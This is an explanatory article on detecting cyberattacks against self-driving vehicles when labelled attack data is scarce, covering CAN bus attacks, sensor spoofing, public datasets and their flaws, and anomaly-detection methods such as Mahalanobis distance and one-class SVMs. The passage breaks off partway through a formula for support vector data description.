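# Detecting attacks on self-driving vehicles when labelled attack data is scarce

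## What does an attack detector in a vehicle look at, and what is a label?

An attack detector, which engineers usually call an intrusion detection system, is a program that monitors the data moving through a vehicle and raises an alarm when some of it appears to come from an attacker. The data may be sensor readings, such as satellite positions or the output of a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light), or the messages that the vehicle's small computers exchange over shared wiring. Some detectors compare this data with stored examples of known attacks. Many others use anomaly detection, which flags data that departs from a model of normal behaviour. A label marks whether a piece of recorded data belongs to an attack. Researchers need labels to train some detectors and to test nearly all of them, but labelled attacks on vehicles are scarce.

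### From sensor to brake

When a self-driving car brakes for an obstacle, the decision passes through several programs. In version 2.0 of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, a perception module identifies the obstacle, a prediction module estimates where it will go, and a planning module chooses a path. A control module turns the path into throttle, brake and steering commands, which a final module passes to the vehicle's hardware. *4C* (2021), a design framework for connected vehicles, describes how these commands travel over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, to electronic control units, which are embedded computers that each have one job, such as running the brakes or the engine. A car may have 80 of them.

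Stabili, Valgimigli and colleagues (2024), in *HackCar*, built the whole chain from sensing to braking into a one-tenth-scale model car. A lidar scans a 270-degree field out to ten metres. One controller searches the scan for obstacles and sends a message with a target brake value over the CAN bus. Another controller reads the message and slows the motor. The message holds one byte of data and includes none of the scan that prompted it.

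False information can enter at either end of this chain. Sensor spoofing means causing a sensor to report something untrue. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes how a wrong measurement in the raw data passes through perception into planning, and from there into commands to the steering and brakes. One bad sensor can mislead the decision-making modules, according to *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In command injection, an attacker with access to the CAN bus sends forged messages directly to the control units, without tampering with the sensors. Althunayyan, Javed and Rana (2025), in *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network*, divide the attacker's entry points into physical ones, chiefly the diagnostic port under the dashboard, and wireless ones such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the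 cellular connection.

Where an attack enters the vehicle limits which detectors can catch it. If an attacker spoofs the lidar, the legitimate control unit sends the resulting brake command at the usual time, so a detector that checks only message timing will miss the attack. A forged brake command leaves the lidar data intact, so a detector may catch it by comparing the sensor data with what the brakes do.

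### The CAN frame

Bosch developed CAN in the 1980s, partly to save wiring. Every control unit connects to the same pair of wires, so every message reaches every unit. Each message is called a frame. *can-train-and-test* (Lampe and Meng, 2023) describes a frame as having an 11-bit identifier, a 4-bit code for the length of the data, a payload of zero to eight bytes and a 16-bit checksum. A few other bits mark the frame's start and end and let receivers acknowledge it.

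The identifier tells receivers what kind of message has arrived and sets its priority. When two units start to transmit together, each sends its identifier one bit at a time. A 0 on the wire overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 and reads back a 0 stops and tries again later. The message with the lowest identifier is therefore sent first. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of ordinary traffic: one identifier might carry engine speed, road speed and the odometer reading every 0.05 seconds, and another the angles of the accelerator and brake pedals every 0.01 seconds. A line from the paper's own recordings, the ROAD dataset, consists of a timestamp, a channel name, the identifier 5E1 and the payload 893FE0070A000080, both in hexadecimal. Carmakers keep the meaning of those bytes secret and change it between models, so many detectors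 work only from timing, or from the payload as a string of bits, with no information about which bits stand for the brake pedal.

Nothing in a frame identifies its sender. By convention, only one control unit normally sends a given identifier, but receivers cannot check this. Lampe and Meng give the example of a door control unit announcing that the car is travelling in reverse at 15 miles per hour, a message the protocol would carry like any other. The checksum doesn't prevent forgery, because it is meant to catch accidental corruption (*Detecting Masquerade Attacks in Controller Area Networks Using Graph Machine Learning*, 2024) and a forger can compute a correct one from the public standard. Cryptographic authentication would help, but eight bytes leave little room for an authentication code, and the extra computation delays real-time messages.

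### Three families of network attack

Cho and Shin raised those objections to authentication in their 2016 paper, *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection*. They also sorted attacks on the bus into the three families that much of the later work uses.

- **Fabrication.** The attacker adds forged frames while the legitimate unit goes on sending its own. The family includes floods of high-priority frames, streams of random ones and forgeries aimed at a single function. Receivers get contradictory messages, and the traffic becomes denser than usual.
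- **Suspension.** The attacker silences a control unit, and some or all of its frames disappear from the bus.
- **Masquerade.** The attacker silences a unit and sends forged frames in its place, at its usual rate.

Fabrication and suspension both change how often frames arrive, so a detector that counts frames can catch them. A masquerade barely changes this, so a detector has to examine the payload, or physical traits of the sender such as the slight drift of its clock. In the best-known demonstration of a remote attack, the researchers Miller and Valasek stopped a Jeep Cherokee on a highway. According to Cho and Shin, the Jeep's collision-prevention system switched itself off under fabrication, and the researchers gained control of the brakes only with a masquerade.

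Published datasets use these names loosely. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) notes that some well-known collections include "masquerade" attacks in which the legitimate frames are still on the bus alongside the forged ones. By Cho and Shin's definition, these are fabrication attacks, which are much easier to detect, so a good score on such data is weak evidence that a detector can catch real masquerades. "Spoofing" is also ambiguous, but in work on CAN it usually means forging frames while every sensor works properly.

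### What a label attaches to

The most fine-grained labels apply to individual frames. Lampe and Meng labelled each frame in their recordings 0 for normal or 1 for attack, using two methods. For floods and random frames, they replayed an attack-free recording, injected the attack, and labelled the frames that were not in the original as attacks. This comparison fails when a forged frame looks just like a legitimate one, so they injected those forgeries through a separate network interface and labelled each frame by the interface it came from. They then gave every frame the same interface name so that a detector could not learn to identify attacks from the name.

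Verma and colleagues' recording software could not mark individual frames, so they published the start and end of each injection instead, with the identifier and payload of the forged frames. Users can work out the frame labels from these.

Many detectors judge traffic one stretch, or window, at a time, so each label has to cover a whole window. In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) follow the usual rule and label a window as an attack if it contains at least one malicious message. If a window holds fifty forged messages and the detector reacts to only one, the whole window still counts as detected. Koltai and colleagues warn that window scores can therefore overstate how well a detector works.

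A label can also cover an entire drive. In one set of ROAD recordings, the researchers used a vulnerability to put the car into a state where it accelerated to a fixed speed whatever the driver did with the accelerator pedal. The recordings begin after the exploit and contain no injected frames, so the attack label applies to the whole recording and not to individual frames. Sensor data can be labelled in the same ways, with a lidar scan or a position fix in place of the frame.

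### Four ways to train a detector

A supervised detector trains on examples labelled normal or attack. Given many frames marked 0 or 1, it might learn that a forged gear message tends to arrive unusually soon after the real one.

A one-class detector, or normal-only detector, trains on data that its developers believe is free of attacks. Koltai and colleagues trained all five detectors in their comparison this way. One of the five learns a boundary around the usual combinations of identifier, message frequency and other statistics, and treats anything outside it as an anomaly.

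An unsupervised detector, in the strict sense, trains on unlabelled data that may contain attacks. A manufacturer would have such data if it collected bus recordings from thousands of customers' cars without knowing whether anyone had tampered with them. Training this way relies on attacks being rare enough not to distort what the detector learns as normal traffic. Semi-supervised training adds a few labelled examples to the unlabelled recordings, such as attacks that engineers staged on a test track.

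Papers on attack detection use "unsupervised" and "semi-supervised" inconsistently. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey of the wider field, uses them in roughly the senses above. Verma and colleagues count a detector that learns the expected timing of each message as unsupervised, although in practice this usually means training on attack-free traffic. Other papers call the same arrangement semi-supervised because someone had to confirm that the data contained no attacks. Related terms include novelty detection, outlier detection and one-class classification, all of which are index terms of *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020). A paper's description of its training data is a safer guide to what the detector learned from than the adjective in its title.

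Lampe and Meng point out that researchers typically still use labelled data to test an unsupervised detector, which is trained without labels, because they could not otherwise measure how well it works.

### Attacks, faults and rare scenes

An anomaly is a departure from a model, and an attacker is only one possible cause. *Systematic Review* (Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti, 2024), a survey of 203 studies of anomaly detection in connected and autonomous vehicles, includes defective components, dangerous road conditions and unusual driver behaviour along with attacks. In an attack, someone intends the effect. A fault is an unintended failure, such as a worn sensor or a broken wire. In a rare but harmless scene, the vehicle works properly and nobody is interfering with it, but the training data contained few similar scenes.

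All three can look alike to a detector. CAN has a safety mechanism that disconnects a control unit from the bus after too many transmission errors. The unit's frames then vanish, as they would in a suspension attack, and a detector that checks for missing identifiers would raise the same alarm in both cases. Similarly, a sudden jump in the vehicle's satellite-derived position could come from a spoofer, a failing receiver or the vehicle leaving a tunnel.

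Unusual but harmless conditions can also cause false alarms. Verma and colleagues deliberately included some in their normal data, such as driving with a door open or a seatbelt unbuckled. Lampe and Meng recorded parked cars in accessory mode, when the engine is off, many control units are inactive and far fewer frames cross the bus. They expect that a detector trained only on driving would raise many false alarms in that state. Drivers who get used to false alarms may ignore a real alarm or turn the detector off.

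When the only labels are normal and attack, a fault such as a broken sensor fits neither. Whoever prepares the dataset must label faults as normal or as attacks, or leave them out, and this choice changes the detector's score. Flagging a broken sensor is correct if the task is to find anything unsafe, but a false alarm if the task is to find attackers.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four counts underlie the usual scores. Suppose that a test contains 10,000 windows of traffic, 100 of them with an attack, and that a detector produces these results:

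| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** (100 windows) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| **Normal** (9,900 windows) | 198 false positives | 9,702 true negatives |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of normal data that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. The detector raised 288 alarms and 90 were real, so its precision is only about 31% despite the low false positive rate.

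The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which here is 180/388, or about 0.46. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so F1 is low when precision is poor, even if recall is high. Accuracy, the share of all windows that the detector classifies correctly, can be high even when precision is poor. It is 97.9% for this detector and would be 99% for one that never raised an alarm.

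F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test, so a high score can be misleading. If half of the 10,000 windows contained attacks, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 98% and an F1 of 0.94. On one dataset, one of Koltai and colleagues' detectors reached an F1 of 79.58%, but its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of normal data left unflagged) was 50%, no better than random guessing. A detector that flags everything would get both scores on a test in which about two thirds of the items are attacks.

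## Why are labelled attacks on vehicles so hard to obtain?

Recording normal CAN traffic is easy, because most cars allow it through the diagnostic port with free software. To record an attack, someone must happen to be logging a vehicle's data when a criminal strikes, which almost never happens, or researchers must attack a vehicle themselves. Such experiments are dangerous and slow, and the results may apply to only one model of car. Researchers have mostly used staged, edited and simulated attacks, many of which are easier to detect than a skilled attacker's would be.

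### Real attacks leave little data behind

Miller and Valasek's remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 is the best-known case. Lampe and Meng note that Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles afterwards. Miller and Valasek published technical accounts of the attack, but a detector needs recorded traffic to learn from. The attack was a masquerade, and five years later Verma and colleagues could find no public recording of a real masquerade on a real car. None of the 13 datasets that Lampe and Meng compared in 2023 lists a Jeep as its vehicle.

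Later demonstrations followed the same pattern. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* (Kordi, Fortier and Miled, 2026) recounts how Tencent's Keen Security Lab took remote control of some functions of a Tesla Model S in 2016 and reported fourteen vulnerabilities in BMW cars two years later. In 2024 Curry and colleagues showed that weaknesses in Kia's online services let them send commands to customers' cars. The Kia attack would be hard to label even with a perfect recording, because the commands arrive through the manufacturer's own service and may produce the same CAN bus frames as a genuine request from the owner.

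Those attackers were all researchers, but thieves attack cars too. Lampe and Meng's table of exploits includes car theft by CAN injection, in which thieves reach the wiring from outside the car and forge the messages they need to drive it away, although Lampe and Meng wrote that they knew of no attacks "in the wild". Koltai and colleagues also mention such thefts. A thief has no reason to record the bus traffic, and the police would recover a recording only if some device in the car had been storing every frame at the time.

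Interference with satellite navigation is hard to label after the fact because an ordinary fault can leave the same trace in the vehicle's log. Labelling an episode as an attack would require separate evidence of a transmitter, such as a recording of the radio signal.

Solaas and colleagues found no real-world attack data in any of the 203 studies they reviewed. They think the most realistic option at present is to attack a vehicle in a secure environment while recording its log.

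### Skill and secrecy

Sending arbitrary frames onto a CAN bus takes little skill, but silencing a control unit or forging a message that makes the car do a particular thing takes a great deal. Verma and colleagues say that researchers often have to work out how to do this again for each vehicle. The bus also has a safety mechanism for faulty control units that can disconnect a careless attacker, as happened to Verma and colleagues many times. A 2016 Chevrolet Silverado likewise disconnected Lampe and Meng if they sent too many forged frames too quickly, though a 2011 Impala rarely did.

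Public data therefore contains many crude attacks but few subtle ones. Koltai and colleagues cite a review of 42 detection methods for in-vehicle networks in which 86% of the works focused on fabrication and only 7% on masquerades. More recent work has turned to masquerades, but researchers still need examples of them to test their methods.

The equipment is also expensive. An experiment can permanently disable a control unit, so a laboratory needs a modern car it can afford to damage, somewhere safe to run it, and people experienced in breaking into such systems. Verma and colleagues add that the laboratory may need legal support. Carmakers may object when someone publishes a working attack. Researchers who discover a new vulnerability may also have to report it to the manufacturer first, which delays the release of the data.

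Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which made the ROAD dataset, reported the vulnerability behind its accelerator attack to the manufacturer and kept the details secret. To disguise the car, it also replaced the identifiers with others that don't preserve the original order of priority, rearranged the signals inside the payloads, removed diagnostic messages and substituted a filler for constant or rare messages. Most detectors can still work with the data because relative timing and the signals survive, but nobody can use ROAD to test a detector that depends on diagnostic traffic or message priority.

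### Staging attacks away from traffic

Forging messages in a car on a public road could be dangerous. In one ROAD experiment, Verma and colleagues forged the four wheel speeds, and the accelerator pedal immediately stopped working. In some runs, the driver had to restart the car before it behaved normally again.

They ran all their attacks on a dynamometer, or rolling road, where the wheels turn on rollers and the car stays in place. This lets someone drive the car during the attack and see what happens to it. But most research groups don't have a dynamometer, and Koltai and colleagues point out that the recordings miss the external conditions of real driving. Attacking a parked car is cheaper but less realistic. Unusually, Lampe and Meng carried out many of their spoofing attacks on the road.

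Test benches are another source of labels. In a hardware-in-the-loop bench, a real control unit exchanges signals with a computer that simulates the rest of the vehicle in real time. A vehicle-in-the-loop rig does the same with a whole car, which "drives" through a virtual environment. Kordi and colleagues describe one such rig, built by Kang and Jeon. The experimenter sets the type of attack, its target, its timing and its duration, and can then repeat the attack exactly. Labelling the data takes little extra work because the experimenter knows when each attack began and ended.

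Test benches also allow more detailed labels than "normal" or "attack". Kordi and colleagues recommend recording the vehicle's operating state along with each attack, because a forged message that has little effect in one state may alter braking or steering in another. They also recommend labelling faults separately from attacks. They cite a bench project by Abboush and colleagues that generated labelled sensor and actuator data by injecting faults. That data can train a detector to recognise abnormal signals, but it includes no attacks.

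Kordi and colleagues note that ordinary test benches simplify or omit conditions such as heat, vibration and electromagnetic disturbance. A detector trained on bench data might therefore raise false alarms in a hot engine compartment. Kordi and colleagues also caution that even a highly realistic bench may not represent the attacks that production vehicles will meet.

The cheapest method is to edit a recording of normal traffic. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology made most of the attacks in their dataset this way, adding, deleting or rewriting frames and adjusting the timestamps. Verma and colleagues object to the adjusted timestamps because an extra frame on a real bus delays others according to their priority, and a person editing a file is unlikely to reproduce those delays. The Eindhoven team imitated a flood by overwriting ten seconds of frames, which disturbs traffic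 much less than a real flood. Editing also doesn't show whether the car would have responded to the forged messages.

ROAD's masquerade attacks are edited recordings of real attacks. Verma and colleagues first forged messages on the real car, sending one straight after each genuine message, and checked that the car responded. They then deleted the genuine messages from the file. Every remaining frame crossed the bus in that order and had a known effect. However, the legitimate control unit was never silenced, and silencing it on a real bus might leave traces, such as a burst of errors. Looking for such traces would not improve a detector's score on ROAD.

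### One car's labels may not fit another

Manufacturers keep their payload encodings secret, so researchers who want to forge a particular signal have to infer its position in the payload from traffic. For ROAD, Verma and colleagues used a program called CAN-D to do this and checked the results by hand. Without that work, researchers are partly guessing when they design an attack. In a three-car dataset from the Hacking and Countermeasure Research Lab (HCRL) in South Korea, the targeted attacks consist of random values sent under identifiers whose function the documentation doesn't give.

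Even an accurate label from one car may not apply to another. ROAD contains an attack that makes the speedometer show its maximum by setting one byte of the messages with a certain identifier to FF, the highest value a byte can hold. A supervised detector might learn that FF in that position means an attack. In another manufacturer's car, messages with the same identifier could carry the state of the doors, and FF could be a normal value.

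Message timing doesn't transfer cleanly between cars either. Verma and colleagues plotted the gaps between successive messages in four cars and found that the normal load on the bus varied widely, so a gap that is suspiciously short in one car may be routine in another.

Lampe and Meng designed can-train-and-test to measure this problem. They recorded equivalent attacks on a Chevrolet Impala, a Silverado, a Traverse and a Subaru Forester, then divided the test data by whether the training data included the car, the attack, both or neither. Collecting labels this way is laborious because researchers must stage the attacks again on every new car. A manufacturer has an advantage because it knows its own encodings and can obtain as many of its own cars as it needs.

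### Spoofing a sensor takes the right equipment

An attack on a satellite-navigation receiver requires a radio transmitter, whose signal also reaches beyond the target. Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024), in *GPS-IDS*, spoofed the receiver of a small self-driving rover to make the AV-GPS dataset. To avoid misleading anyone else's receiver, they worked in open fields and kept the range of the false signal below three metres. This is reasonable for a rover 56 centimetres long travelling at about walking pace, but it would be much harder for a car at motorway speed, because the transmitter would have to stay close to the receiver without affecting other traffic.

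Lidar attacks are more demanding because most involve firing false laser pulses at the sensor, which requires precise timing and a direct line of sight (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025, *Seeing is Deceiving*). The results also depend on the sensor. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), reports that researchers have made a non-existent vehicle appear on certain lidar hardware, but only with a limited number of false points and over narrow angles. Newer lidars have countermeasures, and creating a false object within five metres of one remains difficult. Labelled scans from an older lidar may therefore show an attack that no longer works, or that would look different on the car's current sensor.

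It is also unclear what a label for a sensor attack should mean. Zhang and colleagues stress that a false reading matters only if it gets through the later stages of the driving software. Software that combines lidar with cameras may discard the false object and drive on normally. Someone labelling the recording must decide whether to mark every attempt or only those that changed the car's behaviour. A security team would probably want every attempt marked, though the narrower label might be enough for someone assessing crash risk.

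Researchers do much of this work in simulators for reasons of cost and safety. Yahia and colleagues took outdoor measurements with one commercial lidar, used them to check a geometric model of their attack, and put the model into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They could then vary the attack safely and as often as they liked. The simulator provides exact labels, but the simulated attack data are only as realistic as the sensor model.

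### New attacks make old labels incomplete

Labelled attack data can become outdated when new kinds of attack appear, as in the attack that Yahia and colleagues studied. Earlier researchers had mostly injected false laser pulses or tampered with the sensor. Yahia and colleagues used ordinary reflective surfaces to redirect the lidar's own light, so that objects seem to appear or vanish. The attacker transmits nothing, so every pulse the sensor receives is genuine. A detector trained on labelled examples to recognise forged pulses would therefore find none in this attack.

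Network attacks change too. Solaas and colleagues complain that Car-Hacking, the most common dataset in the studies they reviewed, has only four kinds of attack: a flood, random frames, and forged gear and engine-speed messages. They want the maintainers of benchmark datasets to add new attacks as researchers or companies discover them. The can-train-and-test dataset has nine kinds, including some that Lampe and Meng adapted to get past the defences of newer cars.

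The networks are also changing. Kordi and colleagues describe a move towards Ethernet as the backbone connecting a car's main computers, with CAN remaining at the edges. The newest version of CAN allows up to 2,048 bytes of data per frame, compared with eight in the version that most datasets record. Only one of the 203 studies looked at Ethernet traffic. Even a large library of labelled attacks on classical CAN would provide little information about an attack that crossed from one network to another through a gateway.

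### Where 203 studies got their anomalies

Because so few real attacks are available, researchers in most of the studies that Solaas and colleagues reviewed made their own anomalies or used ones that others had made.

| Source of the anomalies | Studies |
|---|---|
| Random values injected into the data | 48 |
| Attacks staged while recording CAN traffic | 41 |
| Simulated attacks | 28 |
| Anomalies generated by an algorithm | 24 |
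| Real anomalies, mostly in road surfaces | 11 |
| No clear explanation | 50 |

The counts add up to 202, so one study is unaccounted for. Random injection, simulation and generation together cover 100 studies, about half the total. Researchers attacked a real network or laboratory set-up in only about a fifth of the studies. The real anomalies were mostly potholes, bumps and cracks.

Random injection is the weakest substitute for an attack. An attacker picks values for a purpose and may keep them within a plausible range, while random values are often ones the vehicle could never produce. A detector that catches these impossible values may miss an attacker's plausible ones. Simulated attacks can be more purposeful, but they include only what their designers thought of. The 50 unexplained cases are even harder to interpret, because nobody can judge how difficult a test was without knowing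 what the detector had to find.

Datasets described as "real-world" in this literature may contain real recordings of normal behaviour but only simulated attacks. In the review by Solaas and colleagues, 136 studies trained their models on data from real vehicles, 50 used simulations and 15 used both. But Solaas and colleagues counted a study as real-world even if the researchers added simulated attacks to the recordings afterwards.

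The studies are also difficult to compare because only 38 of the 203 used a dataset that came with predefined attacks. In the others, two teams could add different attacks to the same normal recording and report scores that are barely comparable. Only 47 studies reported how much data they had, and 14 reported when it was collected.

Two earlier surveys, both cited by Verma and colleagues, suggest that the review's counts are not unusual for the field, even though it left out supervised detectors. Loukas and colleagues classified 17 papers on CAN detectors and found that six had tested on real attacks in real traffic. Rajbahadur and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on the broader topic of connected vehicles and found that 37 relied on simulated data.

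### Seven datasets and their defects

The main public datasets differ greatly in what they contain. The years below are those of release, and CrySyS appears in its expanded form.

| Dataset | Vehicle | Amount of data | Source of attacks | Main defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (2017) | Kia Soul | 1 h 8 min | Injected into the real car | No frame labels; unclear attack times |
| Car-Hacking (2018) | Hyundai Sonata | 7 h 38 min, including long silences | Injected into the real car | Car parked during attacks, driven in normal data |
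| SynCAN (2019) | None | 24 h 45 min | Simulated | Synthetic signals; no raw frames |
| ROAD (2020) | One undisclosed car | 3 h 27 min | Injected on a rolling road; masquerades edited | One car; disguised data |
| CrySyS | One real car | Over 2.5 h of normal traffic | Fabrications and masquerades | Attacks cover only speed and engine revolutions |
| can-train-and-test (2023) | Three Chevrolets, one Subaru | Nine attack types | Injected on the road or into replayed traffic | Only two manufacturers |
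| AV-GPS (2024) | One-tenth-scale rover; simulated cars | About 19 h from the rover | Radio spoofing; random noise in the simulator | Normal and attack data mostly from separate sessions |

Car-Hacking has the most consequential defect because so many researchers use it. Verma and colleagues decoded some of its signals and found that the car was being driven in the normal recordings but not during the attacks, a defect that editing the data can't fix. When a detector trained on the normal data is tested on the attacks, the parked car may set off alarms by itself. If a supervised detector is trained on whole stretches of traffic from a mix of the files, it may score well just by learning to tell parking from driving.

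The dataset is also smaller than it looks. After the last injection in each attack recording, the bus falls silent, for 22 seconds in one file and about 3,000 seconds in the other three. Verma and colleagues suspect that the idle car went into standby. They advise cutting each file just before the silence, which leaves about two hours and 25 minutes of attack recordings. The normal driving lasts only around 500 seconds (just over eight minutes). That is very little data for learning what normal driving looks like, especially if some must be kept back to measure false alarms.

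AV-GPS has a similar problem. Abrar and colleagues recorded 180 normal circuits and 65 attacks of 300 seconds each, mostly in separate sessions, and merged them afterwards. Any other difference between the sessions could help a detector tell attacks from normal driving. Only the smallest part of the rover data, 636 of nearly 70,000 entries, captures the change from normal driving to attack in a single session.

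The spoofing was also obvious. In one round that Abrar and colleagues plotted, a simple check for impossible speeds would have caught it, because the rover's recorded speed jumped to as much as 80 metres per second, against a normal maximum of 2.5. The recorded speed then dropped to zero. The rover had lost its satellites and was standing still while the operator's map showed it moving towards the false location.

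The simulated part of AV-GPS has a different weakness. Abrar and colleagues ran three five-minute simulations in CARLA and created a spoofed entry for every genuine one by drawing a false position from a normal distribution with the same spread as the vehicle's own positions over the run. Since the simulator logs a position every tenth of a second, the false track can jump a long way between readings. An attacker trying to lead a vehicle gradually off course would not produce such jumps. High scores on this data show that a detector can recognise erratic positions, which is much easier than detecting a gradual attack.

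The attack labels in OTIDS may be wrong. The documentation says that two of the attacks start at about 250 seconds, but Verma and colleagues concluded that they ran through the entire recording. If they are right, anyone who followed the documentation has treated more than four minutes of attack traffic as normal. The recordings also contain special request messages used by the detection method HCRL made them for, and these slightly disturb the timing of all the other messages. The "impersonation" attack is also not a true masquerade.

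Datasets can also be confused with one another. The review by Solaas and colleagues lists results for gear and engine-speed attacks under the OTIDS dataset, but Verma and colleagues describe no such attacks in OTIDS. Both attacks belong to Car-Hacking, a dataset from the same laboratory.

SynCAN avoids labelling errors because its creators at Bosch generated the traffic and knew which signals they had altered. It includes some of the most careful masquerade attacks in any public dataset, such as a value that drifts slowly from the true one to a false one. But its creators acknowledged that the synthetic signals were somewhat cleaner than real ones, and Koltai and colleagues found that the signals were few and behaved similarly. The dataset contains decoded signal values, so detectors that read raw frames can't use it. All the attack-free data is assigned to training, which leaves no separate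 recording for counting false alarms.

The CrySyS dataset, from the Budapest laboratory where Koltai and colleagues work, has improved since Verma and colleagues examined it in 2020. It then offered about half an hour of normal traffic and a program for simulating masquerade attacks by editing the recorded file. The program could change only whole bytes, while real signals often begin or end partway through a byte. The current version has 26 normal recordings from city streets, country roads and motorways, along with ready-made attacks, some of which alter two signals together.

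ROAD and can-train-and-test are the strongest CAN datasets. ROAD has stealthy forged messages whose effects its makers checked on the car, and about three hours of normal traffic, although only two of its 12 normal recordings were made on the road. can-train-and-test covers more cars and more kinds of attack. But its floods and random frames were added to replayed traffic, and a replayed control unit can't react to an attack as a live one might, for instance by switching to a safe mode.

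None of the CAN datasets in the table comes from a self-driving car, and neither does the wider set that Koltai and colleagues assembled in 2026, which adds a Volvo, an Opel, a Renault and a laboratory bench. AV-GPS comes from a self-driving machine, but one that weighs 2.5 kilograms and navigates by satellite without using cameras or lidar. The experiments by Yahia and colleagues came closer to testing a self-driving car. They drove an experimental vehicle running Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, and traced the effect of the false lidar points through to emergency braking.

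What counts as normal behaviour depends on how much of the driving is automated. Solaas and colleagues expect detectors in conventional cars to look partly for departures from a driver's usual habits, and detectors in highly automated cars to concentrate on the sensors and decision-making software. Only one of the 203 studies they reviewed specified the degree of automation its detector was meant for.

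## How can a detector learn from normal driving alone?

A detector can learn from normal driving alone, without labelled attacks, by modelling how a vehicle's readings usually behave together and giving a high anomaly score to any that don't fit. The model may be an ellipse or a more flexible boundary around the normal data, a set of random cuts through it, a compressed copy of it, or a forecast of the next message. Every method assumes something about where attacks will fall relative to normal readings, though papers rarely state the assumption. Undetected attacks in the training data can also distort the model.

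Ruff and colleagues express the common idea in terms of probability. If x is one observation, such as a car's road speed and engine speed at one moment, then p(x) is the probability density of normal driving at x, which is high where normal observations cluster. An observation is an anomaly if p(x) ≤ τ, where the threshold τ is low enough that normal driving rarely falls below it. This works only if normal data fills a small part of the space of possible observations, which they call the concentration assumption. CAN traffic usually satisfies it, since an eight-byte payload has about 18 billion billion possible values and a car uses very few of them.

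### Two ordinary readings in an unlikely pair

Suppose an engineer standardises road speed and engine speed by subtracting each signal's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a reading of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above average. Suppose also that the two signals have a correlation of 0.9, because the engine usually turns faster when the car moves faster.

Compare the pair (1.5, 1.5), a fast car with a fast engine, with (1.5, −1.5), a fast car whose engine is turning slowly. If each signal follows a bell curve, about 13% of its normal readings lie at least this far from average, so a detector that checked one signal at a time would pass both pairs. The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

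D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the pair of readings written as a column and m is the pair of averages. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each signal on its diagonal and their covariance elsewhere. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. For two standardised signals x₁ and x₂ with correlation r, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.9, the denominator is 0.19. The pair (1.5, 1.5) gives a D² of (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19, or about 2.4. The pair (1.5, −1.5) gives (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19, which is 45. If the two signals jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 99% of normal pairs have a D² below 9.2. The first pair is well within that limit, while the second is far above it.

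An attacker who forged the speed messages but not the engine messages could produce this kind of mismatch. A driver coasting downhill in neutral could also produce it, and the detector would raise a false alarm.

The limit of 9.2 defines an ellipse around the normal data, which is often the wrong shape. In a car with a manual gearbox, engine speed is proportional to road speed within each gear, so the normal readings form several straight lines that spread apart as road speed increases. An ellipse that covers all the lines also covers the gaps between them, so the detector could miss a forged pair of readings that falls in a gap.

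### Boundaries that follow the data

The one-class support vector machine can draw a more flexible boundary. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, designed it to find a small region containing most of the training data, which is an easier task than estimating the density everywhere. The method solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

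subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The n training observations are x₁ to xₙ. The function Φ maps each of them into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat plane can correspond to a curved boundary in the original space. The vector w sets the plane's direction, and the offset ρ, together with the length of w, sets its distance from the origin. The slack ξᵢ measures how far observation i falls short of the plane and is zero if it doesn't fall short. The solution puts the plane as far from the origin as possible while keeping most of the data on the far side. The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, controls how many observations may fall short, because a smaller ν increases the penalty on each unit of slack.

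Nobody has to calculate Φ. The solution needs only the products k(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y), and k is known as the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), which is close to 1 for similar observations and close to 0 for very different ones. The width c determines how quickly the similarity fades. A new observation x raises an alarm when

Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) < ρ

The optimisation sets the weights αᵢ, which each lie between 0 and 1/(νn) and add up to 1. The detector therefore raises an alarm when the weighted similarity between a new observation and the training data is too low. Training observations with a weight above zero are called "support vectors", and the detector can discard the rest after training.

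Any training observation left outside the boundary must have the maximum weight, 1/(νn). Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn observations can have that weight, so ν is an upper bound on the share of training data left outside. By similar reasoning, ν is a lower bound on the share of training data that are support vectors. With 10,000 training observations and ν = 0.01, at most 100 end up outside and at least 100 are support vectors. In a toy example from Schölkopf and colleagues with ν = 0.1, 3% of the points were outside and 24% were support vectors.

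With enough data, and under mild conditions, both shares approach ν. A detector with ν = 0.01 that judged ten windows of traffic a second would then raise about six false alarms a minute, even if driving conditions never changed. ν does not limit missed attacks, because the optimisation uses no information about attacks.

Support vector data description encloses the data in a ball instead of putting a plane in front of it. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, give the method in full, and Chang, Lee and Lin write the problem compactly:

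minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

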